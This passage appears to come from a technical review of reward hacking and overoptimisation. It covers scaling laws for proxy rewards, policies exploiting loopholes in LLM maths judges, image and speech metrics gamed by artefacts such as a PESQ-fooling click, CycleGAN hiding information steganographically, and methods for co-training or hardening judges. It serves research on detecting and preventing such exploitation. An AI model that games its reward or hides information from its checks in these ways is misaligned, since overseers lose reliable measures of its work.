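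Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

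The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable, relative to a reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries with DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. Quality generally rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference. When the limit on this distance was loose, quality often peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results are not evidence for the logarithm in particular.

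### How far the preference data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one for the best gain a policy can achieve. They assume that the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point, and the preference data consist of M comparisons, then

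gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit from K applies because a policy that starts with no information about the scores can raise their average by at most σ√(2K) within a divergence of K. This accounts for the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, where the gold score grows with the square root of the divergence. The limit from M applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, and give no information about any other answer. The best of N normal draws is typically only about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

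Suppose a developer has 300,000 comparisons and one possible answer in 1,000 is relevant. The data then cap the gain at about 3.6σ. Doubling the comparisons raises the cap to only about 3.8σ and justifies increasing the policy's allowed KL divergence by only about 0.7. The earlier curves gave no rule for adjusting that allowance. The theorem sets a cap on the gain but does not predict the fall in quality beyond it, because the proxy in the proof makes the best possible use of the data, and a policy optimised against such a proxy would not lose quality.

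To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score for n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, a linear fit to √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this score, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M.

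A line in log M explained 99.0 percent, so this test barely distinguishes it from the predicted form. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) was more clearly the better fit. The gold scores for the four prompts examined were skewed rather than normal, so the rule may hold in more cases than its proof covers. But the experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy, and no people rated the answers.

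### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

Developers often choose a judge by how accurately it ranks a fixed set of examples. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether that accuracy predicts how well the judge trains a policy to write stories. The 32-billion-parameter gold judge learned from pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes and agreed with the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs. It then labelled pairs of human-written stories to train smaller judges, some of which gave only a verdict while others wrote out their reasoning first.

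The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. But when policies trained on each judge's choices between freshly written stories, those trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judges and policies of four billion parameters, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 points, compared with 803 for the one trained with the reasoning judge.

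The policy trained on the reasoning judge then fell from 803 to 501 points, below the 542 of a policy trained for the same number of steps with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge. On the usual Elo scale, this drop means that the gold judge would prefer the later policy's story to the earlier one's only about 15 percent of the time.

This is weak evidence that reasoning itself does harm, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods. The gold judge also gives only verdicts, so it may share errors with the smaller verdict-only judges, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, the same gold judge supplied both the accuracy test and the ratings, and agreement with it on a fixed set of human stories was a poor guide to which judge would train the policy it rated higher.

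### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which errors a policy can reach. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies language-model judges that compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer. Some of these judges accept certain answers that contain no mathematics. Lyu and colleagues asked which of 14 known families of such answers a policy would exploit first.

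A policy can learn a pattern only if it sometimes produces the pattern and the judge accepts it. They call the combination exposure:

exposure = answers per update × share showing the pattern × judge's acceptance rate.

Each update used 256 answers. If 1 percent of them show pattern A and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, the judge rewards A about 2.3 times per update. If 3 percent show pattern B and the judge accepts it 40 percent of the time, it rewards B about 3.1 times. The policy should therefore exploit B first, even though the judge is more likely to accept an answer that shows A.

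Before training, the researchers measured acceptance rates on 471 problems and sampled the starting policy 4,000 times to see how often it produced each pattern. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy showed any of the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so they added the patterns to its fine-tuning data. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and they rotated the amounts so that every pattern appeared at every level. They then ran GRPO 36 times against seven judges and used a hidden checker to identify which answers were actually correct.

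The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. The table shows how well each measure, taken before training, predicted exploitation. The last column gives the probability, across the 24 runs with the four main judges, that the measure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure taken before training | First exploited pattern ranked top | Exploited patterns ranked above others |
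|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy produces the pattern | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern ranked highest on the product of the two factors but not on either factor alone. Exposure also predicted when exploitation began, since doubling it roughly halved the number of updates before that point. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9 percent accuracy was exploited in all three runs, while the model it was built from, with 93.3 percent accuracy, was exploited in one of three.

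Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems. GRPO divides each score by the spread within its group of eight answers, so a rare reward counts for more. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore influenced the policy about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

The main runs used about a quarter of their fine-tuning examples to add the patterns, which is far from ordinary training. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests with only two patterns, at 3 to 3.8 percent of the data, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six. When a rule blocked one pattern outright, exposure predicted correctly in three of four runs.

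These results are strong evidence for the method, but they cover only one small policy, one kind of problem and patterns that people already knew. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, that exploit later gave way to another pattern that the judge accepted more often.

### Image reward models and their artefacts

A reward model's errors show up in the images of the generator trained on it. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model, on several frozen rewards. HPS predicts which image people would prefer. Grounding DINO, an object detector, checks whether the requested objects appear. ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model, judges whether the image matches its prompt.

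Training on HPS produced images with vivid, oversaturated colours and striking backgrounds, but they matched their prompts less well. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. All the rewards left structural faults such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether reward models can detect such faults, using 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one as faulty. HPS scored the other image higher in 53 percent of pairs, barely better than chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. The best existing model, ImageReward, was correct in 68 percent of pairs, with ties counted as half. A policy trained on these rewards therefore gets little extra reward for avoiding the faults.

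Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made training steadier, but the colours remained oversaturated. Hong and colleagues added another judge, ArtifactReward, a vision-language model that estimates whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They tuned its instructions on about 200 example images, and it was right on 80 percent of the test pairs. The table gives GPT-4o's scores for the one- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro on a separate benchmark.

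| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Overall, 1B | Realism, 7B | Overall, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.359 | 0.475 | 0.451 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.329 | 0.517 | 0.469 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.370 | 0.580 | 0.485 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.379 | 0.570 | 0.516 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.401 | 0.647 | 0.523 |

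The combination beat both of its parts on every measure here. Every reward improved the smaller model, even on realism, which complicates the claim that these rewards damage the images. The evidence of harm is clearer for the larger model, which started from a higher level, because HPS lowered both its realism and its overall score. ArtifactReward brought the largest gains in realism but somewhat lowered aesthetic scores, and it is another frozen network that a policy could learn to exploit. GPT-4o may also miss some faults that people would notice.

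The training algorithm GRPO can amplify a reward model's errors, as it can a discriminator's, because it divides by the spread of the scores (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*). Four images with evenly spaced scores from 0.366 to 0.369 give the same training signal as four with evenly spaced scores from 0.360 to 0.390, although the smaller differences may be pure noise.

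The remedy keeps each reward's raw difference from the group's average and raises the size of that difference to a power greater than one. With a power of two, a difference ten times as large counts 100 times as much, so small differences have little effect. The method then rescales the whole batch to keep training stable. When FLUX.1 Dev, a large image generator, was trained with ordinary group scaling, its score on a test of whether images match their prompts dropped to 0.54. With the new scaling, it reached 0.67. Both runs used the same reward model, so some of the exploitation came from the way training used its rewards.

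### Written formulas under the same pressure

PESQ is a formula for rating recorded speech, standardised in 2001 for telephone networks. It compares a processed recording with the clean original. It adjusts the two to the same loudness, converts them into a representation based on human hearing, and turns the differences into a score, where higher is better. In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained a network to remove noise from speech using only a differentiable version of PESQ as the objective.

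The network scored 3.82 on PESQ, against 1.97 for the noisy recordings and 2.78 for the same network trained on squared error. But on POLQA, the standard that replaced PESQ, it scored 1.46, below the 3.11 for the noisy recordings. Ten audio experts rated its output worst of everything they heard, including the noisy recordings, probably because it added high-pitched artefacts. They rated the version trained on squared error highest.

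A second network was trained to raise PESQ while distorting the signal as much as possible. It learned to put a loud click at the start of each recording. The researchers found the reason in PESQ's source code. PESQ estimates loudness from the sum of the squared signal, and one huge value dominates that sum. Later steps multiply the first value by zero, which removes a click placed there. Changing only the first value of each noisy recording raised the average PESQ score from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard at the time.

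Replacing the sum with a measure that extreme values hardly affect stopped the trick, and the corrected formula still correlated at 0.97 with the original PESQ scores. The change did not stop the first network's exploit, which had a different cause.

The differentiable version of PESQ can be exploited without exploiting PESQ itself. The researchers directly adjusted the individual values in six recordings to improve the differentiable score. The official PESQ score rose from 1.91 to 3.76 on average, but on some recordings the official score eventually began to fall while the differentiable score kept improving.

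A written formula can also fail because it measures the output only through a trained network. CycleGAN, an image-translation method, trains one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs. Discriminators check that both kinds of image look realistic. To make the map preserve the photograph's content, a fixed loss compares each photograph with its reconstruction.

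In Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, the reconstructions contained details that were not visible in the maps. A pattern of black dots on a white roof was reproduced exactly, although that part of the map looked solid grey. A map cannot visibly record every roof colour and tree, so the network that made the maps had learned to store the missing details in a faint, fine-grained pattern, and the network that made the reconstructions had learned to read it. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 or ordinary JPEG compression was enough to disrupt the reconstruction.

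The loss correctly measured the reconstructions as close to the originals, but it did not constrain how the map carried the information. During training, the second network also came to need a fainter signal to produce a chosen photograph, which made it easier to carry the information in the map. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) later added a filter that removes fine detail from the generated images before the second network receives them. This improved results when the researchers used generated microscope images to train a program to outline cell nuclei.

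### How exploiting a formula differs from exploiting a network

PESQ allows a fairly close comparison because developers train on it both as a formula and through a network that learns to predict it. In *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026) examined one speech system trained each way. Both systems combined PESQ with other losses, as is usual. The network kept training alongside its speech system, so it was a co-trained judge. The table gives the official PESQ scores.

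| How training used PESQ | Test recordings like the training data | Different recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Formula: not used | 2.91 | 1.85 |
| Formula: high weight | 3.73 | 2.32 |
| Predicting network: not used | 3.35 | 2.21 |
| Predicting network: used | 3.42 | 2.16 |

Training on the formula raised PESQ on both familiar and unfamiliar recordings. When the network was the training objective instead, PESQ rose slightly on familiar recordings and fell on unfamiliar ones, probably because the network had learned to predict PESQ from too narrow a range of examples. The two speech systems have different designs, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable.

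Twelve audio experts generally preferred the versions trained without PESQ. The fitted preference model predicts that listeners would choose the version trained without the formula over the version that gave it a high weight about 85 percent of the time. Training with the formula therefore raised the PESQ score without improving the sound, while training with the network did not reliably raise the score.

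A formula has the same errors for every dataset, and people can find their cause by reading it, whereas a network's errors depend on its training examples, and people usually have to find them by testing outputs. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 patterns this way, but such an audit misses any pattern that nobody thought to test. In both cases, exploitation continued after one error was fixed. PESQ had other weaknesses, and in two of the runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern to appear, the policy exploited a different one 10 or 20 updates later.

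More preference data and larger reward models can delay exploitation, but PESQ is a fixed formula that more recordings would not change. Distance from the starting policy is also a more useful warning for a reward model, because its errors tend to grow as outputs become less like its training data. A formula has no training data, and changing a single value in a recording was enough to exploit PESQ. Even for networks, distance is only a rough guide, since invisible changes to an image can greatly reduce a Fréchet distance computed from a network's features.

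## Updating the judge during training

A frozen judge keeps rewarding an error however often a policy exploits it, but a co-trained judge should learn to stop. For example, if a policy starts padding its answers, padded answers become common among the judge's negative examples, and the judge learns to score them low. *AdvFD* applied this idea to the features behind a Fréchet distance, and other researchers have tried it on language models, image generators and a music system. Their results mostly favour updating the judge, but few of the experiments isolate the effect of the updates.

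### Freezing the discriminator in adversarial distillation

The closest comparison comes from generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which Chi and colleagues used to train small student models on GPT-5-Chat's answers. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra layer that turns the features of an answer's last token into a single score. During a warm-up pass through 200,000 prompts, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to distinguish them from the student's.

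GRPO then trains the student on the discriminator's scores for two adversarial passes. Each step also updates the discriminator on the Bradley–Terry loss, comparing each of the student's eight answers to a prompt with the teacher's one recorded answer.

For the frozen version, Chi and colleagues fine-tuned a student for one pass and trained a discriminator on its answers for two more passes, then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. Within about 300 steps, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, roughly four times the teacher's average of 329 on the main test set. When the discriminator was trained alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

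The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the two discriminators were also trained differently. The frozen one had trained for two passes against a student that never changed, so it may have been easier to exploit from the start. Freezing GAD's own discriminator partway through a run would have been a cleaner test. Chi and colleagues also describe the failure only by answer length and give no quality scores for the student that exploited the frozen discriminator.

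The co-trained students also drifted towards longer answers, though far less. The largest student's answers averaged 322 tokens on the main test set before distillation and 439 afterwards. On Dolly, a test set from a different source, its answers averaged 263 tokens, compared with 149 for the teacher and 151 for a student that was only fine-tuned. An ideal discriminator would penalise a difference that large, so co-training probably limited the drift without eliminating it.

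GPT-4o graded each answer against its own reference answer, where a score of 50 meant parity. The largest student scored 52.1 on the main test, above the 51.7 of its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. On Vicuna, a set of 80 questions, the same student scored 50.0 before any distillation, and the teacher scored 49.9. Since GPT-4o's scores for GPT-5-Chat and a small open model barely differed on those questions, they are a poor guide to differences of a point or two. The human comparisons did not include the frozen discriminator.

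### Keeping the two networks in balance

Updating the judge makes training depend on how evenly matched the student and discriminator remain. With a seven-billion-parameter student, GAD scored 50.8 on the main test, against 49.2 for fine-tuning alone. Without the discriminator's warm-up, it scored 49.0, slightly below fine-tuning alone. Without the student's warm-up, it scored 49.7, which Chi and colleagues attribute to a discriminator that could too easily tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Increasing the discriminator's size from three to seven billion parameters lowered the score of a three-billion-parameter student from 48.9 to 47.8.

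*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a conflict between the discriminator's Bradley–Terry loss and GRPO. The loss compares the student's answers with the teacher's, whereas GRPO compares the student's answers with one another. If the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers score 0 and 2, the average loss is 0.41. If both student answers score 1, the average student score is the same but the loss falls to 0.31. For any fixed average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same, which leaves GRPO with no training signal.

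This is consistent with the earlier result that an ideal discriminator's score is the log density ratio. If the teacher often gives answer A, A also appears on the teacher's side of the comparisons, which raises its score above B's. But the training data hold one recorded answer per prompt, and long answers almost never repeat exactly. The discriminator must therefore generalise from other prompts to rank the student's answers, and the loss does little to train it directly to do so.

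In a full GAD run, Cui and colleagues found that in about 8.5 percent of groups, the spread of the eight scores was less than 15 percent of the spread across all answers at that step. This proportion barely changed during training. Dividing by such a small spread magnifies the discriminator's random errors. When the researchers added 5 percent noise to the scores, the top-ranked answer changed in about one group in eight.

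They also retrained GAD with one adversarial pass instead of two and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B, grade the answers. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, GAD beat plain fine-tuning on the main test for three of four students. The exception was the smallest student, with one billion parameters, for which GAD scored 42.6 and fine-tuning scored 43.0.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss when the spacing of the eight sorted scores departs from that of a bell curve, and stretches the larger differences between scores before GRPO uses them. This raised the smallest student's score to 44.7 and a three-billion-parameter student's from 48.4 to 50.2. The penalty favors the same spread even when all eight answers are equally close to the teacher's, so it may create some arbitrary differences, though its weight in the loss is small, at 0.01.

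### Mixing older answers into the negatives

A discriminator trained only on the latest answers can forget what it learned from earlier ones. Ma and colleagues describe a student that switches from inventing answers to refusing to answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the teacher answers correctly 80 percent of the time, invents an answer 10 percent and refuses 10 percent. The student used to invent answers 70 percent of the time, but now it refuses 70 percent, invents 10 percent and answers correctly 20 percent.

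The ideal scores are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for a correct answer, log(0.1/0.1) = 0 for an invented one and log(0.1/0.7) = −1.95 for a refusal. The student's average score is about −1.1. Invented answers score well above that average, so GRPO makes them more common again, and the student can alternate between inventing answers and refusing.

Ma and colleagues therefore keep a pool of recent comparisons and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. In the example, suppose the pool dates from when 70 percent of the student's answers were invented, 10 percent were refusals and 20 percent were correct. The combined negatives are then 40 percent invented answers, 40 percent refusals and 20 percent correct answers. Invented answers and refusals both score −1.39, below the student's new average of −0.83, so GRPO discourages both.

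The pool also changes the scores in their two-answer example, in which the teacher gives A 80 percent of the time and the student gives it 20 percent. If the student gave A half the time in the pooled answers, the combined negatives contain A with probability 0.35 and B with probability 0.65. The gap between the two scores becomes

log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) ≈ 2.01,

compared with 2.77 when all the negatives are new. Ma and colleagues regard the smaller gap as an advantage because the reward reacts less to a single version of the student. With only two kinds of answer, though, GRPO's rescaling gives the same update for either gap. As they point out, the pool affects the student only when it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores in a group, as it did for invented answers and refusals.

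Old answers can also push the student past its target. If the student reached the teacher's 80 percent while the pool still held A and B equally, A would score about 0.77 higher than B, and the student would keep increasing A. The pool holds 4,096 comparisons, which cover only about the last 16 steps, so this bias should shrink as the student settles. Ma and colleagues prove that pooling makes the reward more accurate overall, but they assume that it reduces the discriminator's random error by more than the bias it adds. That assumption needs to be tested by experiment.

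In their experiments, pooled comparisons replaced new ones, so both methods used the same number of discriminator examples and updates. The researchers trained each of two students three times with each method, and each pair of runs shared a warm-up and data order. The table gives average scores over four test sets, where 50 again means parity with a reference answer.

| Student | Grader | Fine-tuning | GAD | GAD with older answers |
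|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Older answers improved the average by 1.0 to 2.0 points, and they helped in all 24 combinations of student, grader and test set. For the Qwen student graded by Qwen3.5-27B, they added more than ten times what adversarial training alone had added to fine-tuning. The combinations share prompts and answers, so they amount to far fewer than 24 independent tests, and no people rated the answers. Still, this is the best-controlled result on how to update a discriminator for language models.

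The evidence that the pool makes training steadier is weaker. Ma and colleagues compared one run with the pool and one without it, checking before each of 748 updates how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's. This accuracy fell below 50 percent six times without the pool and once with it. Each discriminator scored a different student, so the students may account for part of the difference. Average accuracy was about 90 percent in both runs, so the discriminators could still easily tell the students' answers from the teacher's.

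### Updating only when generated outputs score well

Another way to keep the networks in balance is to update the judge only when the generator's scores rise too high. Mao and colleagues did this in Adv-GRPO, which trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore as the judge. Whenever the generated images scored higher on average than reference images from another generator, Qwen-Image, they retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image network to rank the reference images higher.

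Updating the judge during training with Adv-GRPO raised the generator's PickScore from 21.70 to 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 it reached with a frozen judge. Adding a KL penalty to training with the frozen judge prevented most of the gain, giving a score of only 21.84. Twelve expert evaluators compared images for 100 prompts and preferred the quality of the Adv-GRPO images 70 percent of the time.

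However, unlike the frozen version, Adv-GRPO also had access to the reference images, so the updates may not explain the whole difference. The updates also left some of PickScore's bias in place. Evaluators found the Adv-GRPO images more attractive than the original generator's in 72.6 percent of comparisons, but training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality.

A second version replaced PickScore with a discriminator made of trainable heads on frozen DINOv2 features. Evaluators preferred the resulting generator's image quality to that of the one trained on frozen PickScore in 93.5 percent of comparisons. The share of requested text rendered correctly also rose from 0.59 to 0.69, although the reward did not measure this. A third version rewarded correct text, and evaluators found its images more attractive than the baseline's in 85.3 percent of comparisons. But that version also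 rewarded similarity to the reference images, using a fixed measure, and did not update a judge, so its success is not evidence for co-training.

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to a program that plays chords along with a live melody and must choose each chord without hearing what comes next. The program's main reward comes from frozen networks that judge whether a melody and its chords belong together. When trained on that reward, the program learned to repeat a few safe chords. One musician complained that an earlier system of this kind kept giving "the same two chords".

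Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that compares the policy's chords with those in real songs, without seeing the melody. For the first 200 policy updates, they updated the discriminator once every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only when the average reward it gave over the last three policy updates exceeded 1.0. The reward is −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the chords are real, so a reward of 1.0 corresponds to a probability of about 63 percent. The discriminator received 40 updates in the first phase and only 27 during the remaining 800 policy updates.

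The table shows how often the melody's note belonged to the chord (harmony) and roughly how many distinct patterns the chords contained (diversity). The unfamiliar songs came from a collection the policy had not trained on.

| Training | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unfamiliar songs | Diversity, unfamiliar songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
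| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Chords in the original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator raised diversity close to that of real songs without reducing harmony. The gain in diversity persisted across three runs of each method and with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. But Wu and colleagues did not test a frozen discriminator, so the experiment is better evidence for adding a discriminator than for updating it during training.

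In a study with 12 experienced musicians, the new system scored significantly higher than the earlier one for how quickly it adapted and how much control the musicians felt they had. The earlier system had also trained on fewer songs and without a bonus for varied output, so the discriminator may not be the only reason for the higher scores.

The discriminator could not replace the other safeguards. When Wu and colleagues removed their written penalties for silence, repetition and invalid output, the policy began to produce chord sequences that broke the required format, and restoring just the penalty for invalid output fixed this. Giving the discriminator the melody as well as the chords lowered diversity to 23.5. Wu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator memorised particular melody-chord pairs.

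### Training the judge on checked answers

In mathematics, a rule-based checker can supply examples that are known to be correct. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) started with a checker that rarely accepts a wrong answer but often rejects a right one because it can't read the formatting. On one test, it accepted 360 answers, of which 345 were correct, but the test contained 549 correct answers. They therefore trained a reward model that reads the problem, a reference answer and the policy's solution. The reward model judged 89.4 percent of solutions correctly, compared with 79.9 percent for the checker.

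In each step of Cooper, the policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and GRPO trains it on the reward model's scores. Cooper then picks one solution that the checker accepts and has another language model rewrite it to reach a wrong result. Once the checker confirms that the rewrite is wrong, Cooper trains the reward model to score the original above the rewrite. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

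| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Written checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Reward model updated during training (Cooper) | 58.0 | 42.7 |

Training against the frozen reward model left both policies much worse than when they started. The Qwen policy may have declined more than the table's stated average of 38.9 implies, because its five published scores average 29.2. The collapse began around step 120, as the frozen model's rewards rose towards their maximum of 1.0. The updated model's rewards stayed near 0.5.

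The reward model's accuracy on the fixed test stayed near 89.7 percent throughout Cooper's updates. Two judges with almost the same accuracy therefore had opposite effects on the policy, which is further reason to doubt that accuracy on fixed examples predicts whether a judge will remain reliable during training.

It is less clear why the updates worked. The negatives were altered copies of correct solutions, not the outputs that had exploited the frozen model, so the reward model never trained directly on its own mistakes. The updates also added many new examples that had passed the checker. Hong and colleagues did not train a reward model on a similar number of these examples and then freeze it, so the benefit may come partly from better training data.

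Cooper's advantage over the written checker alone was only about half a point. Cooper also requires a reference answer and a reliable checker, which are unavailable for tasks such as writing stories. Where they are available, the checker alone provides most of the improvement, and there is no judge to exploit.

### Hardening a judge before freezing it

Developers can also expose a judge to deliberate attacks before training begins and then freeze it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin did this with reward models and search-ranking models in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026). Their attacks edit an answer that people rejected, for up to 512 steps, to try to raise its score above that of the preferred answer.

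To harden a reward model, they make a single edit to an answer in the training data and add a penalty proportional to

max(0, score of edited answer − score of original answer)².

This quantity is 0.25 if an edit raises the score from 1.0 to 1.5, and zero if the edit lowers the score. The researchers combined several kinds of edit with small changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the network.

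The combined training reduced the success rate of simple spelling and word-order changes from 93.3 to 62.7 percent, and that of token swaps chosen using the reward model's gradients from 95.3 to 64.7 percent. Swaps suggested by a language model still succeeded 97.0 percent of the time, down from 99.3 percent, although they needed more edits than before. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a preferred answer raised its score 0.03 percent of the time, down from 2.33 percent. Protection against one kind of attack often did little against another, so hardening a reward model depends on anticipating how a policy will exploit it.

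Tamber and colleagues then used the hardened reward models to train an eight-billion-parameter language model. The policy stayed closer to its starting point than one trained with an ordinary reward model. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the two policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. With the weaker of two KL penalties and moderate hardening, it rated the hardened model's policy better 46.3 percent of the time and the ordinary model's policy better 42.6 percent of the time. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1 and 39.9 percent.

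A more heavily hardened reward model fit held-out human preferences slightly worse than the ordinary one but still trained a better policy. All these gains are small, and the policy trained with the ordinary reward model also improved on the original language model, so the test did not include the kind of collapse that Cooper prevented. It also did not include a co-trained judge. Hardening does keep the objective fixed throughout the policy's training.

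### Learning the reference's errors

Even a discriminator that nobody can exploit rewards resemblance to its reference examples, which is not the same as quality. Suppose a teacher makes a particular arithmetic mistake 30 percent of the time and the student makes it 10 percent of the time. The ideal score is log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 for the mistake and log(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 for the correct answer. Training on these scores would make the student's arithmetic worse, and a more accurate discriminator would do so more reliably.

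Mao and colleagues used this property deliberately. When they used anime pictures as the reference images, their generator learned to draw in an anime style, and science-fiction pictures gave it a science-fiction style. The discriminator pushes the generator toward whatever distinguishes the reference set, even if people wouldn't consider the change an improvement.

Adding a reward for the task itself can offset this, but the two rewards need careful weighting. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight on their discriminator, harmony fell from 0.497 to 0.456 and diversity did not improve. Cooper instead avoids the problem by using a checker that selects solutions because they are correct, not because they come from a particular source.

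### Errors that the judge and policy share

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that a judge and a policy updated together often converge on shared blind spots instead of losing them. This claim is part of their general hypothesis about reward hacking, and the experiments above do not test it directly. Such convergence could still happen in simple ways.

An update can remove an error only if the judge's inputs reveal it and the positive examples don't contain it. The music discriminator never receives the melody, so further updates would not teach it to penalise chords that clash with the melody. If Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3 both drew hands badly in the same way, the flaw would appear in both the positive and negative examples, and a discriminator would not learn to penalise it.

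A judge that is updated only when generated images outscore the references can also miss exploitation below that threshold. Suppose reference images average 23.0 on PickScore and a generator raises its own average from 21.7 to 22.8 by oversaturating its colours. The generated images still score below the references, so the judge is never trained to penalise the oversaturation.

The co-trained judge described in the previous section, a network that predicted the speech metric PESQ, did not reliably help.

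If the judge and the policy share an error, the judge's score cannot reveal it. Counting tokens was enough to expose the long answers in GAD, but finding a shared error in reasoning or factual accuracy would require human reviewers or a judge trained on different examples.

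## Learned judges in new settings

A judge that worked well for training one model may not work for training another or for screening new data. During training, it only had to rank the outputs its own generator was producing, and a new generator may produce very different ones.

### Turing learning's classifiers on unfamiliar controllers

Turing learning produces classifiers as well as robot controllers, and Li and colleagues suggested using the classifiers to detect robots that behave abnormally. They tested the classifiers on 14,641 (11⁴) controllers spread evenly over the whole range of possibilities, with each of the four wheel speeds taking 11 values between −1 and 1. A replica ran each controller in ten trials among ten genuine robots. To limit false alarms, a robot counted as counterfeit only if the classifier gave it that label in all ten trials. Accuracy was again the average of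 the rates for genuine and counterfeit robots.

In each generation, Li and colleagues tested the classifier with the highest reward. Averaged over 30 runs, its accuracy rose for about five generations, dropped, and then fluctuated between 62 and 80 percent for the rest of the 1,000 generations. Better classifiers were available throughout, and the most accurate one in each generation improved almost steadily, ending above 95 percent.

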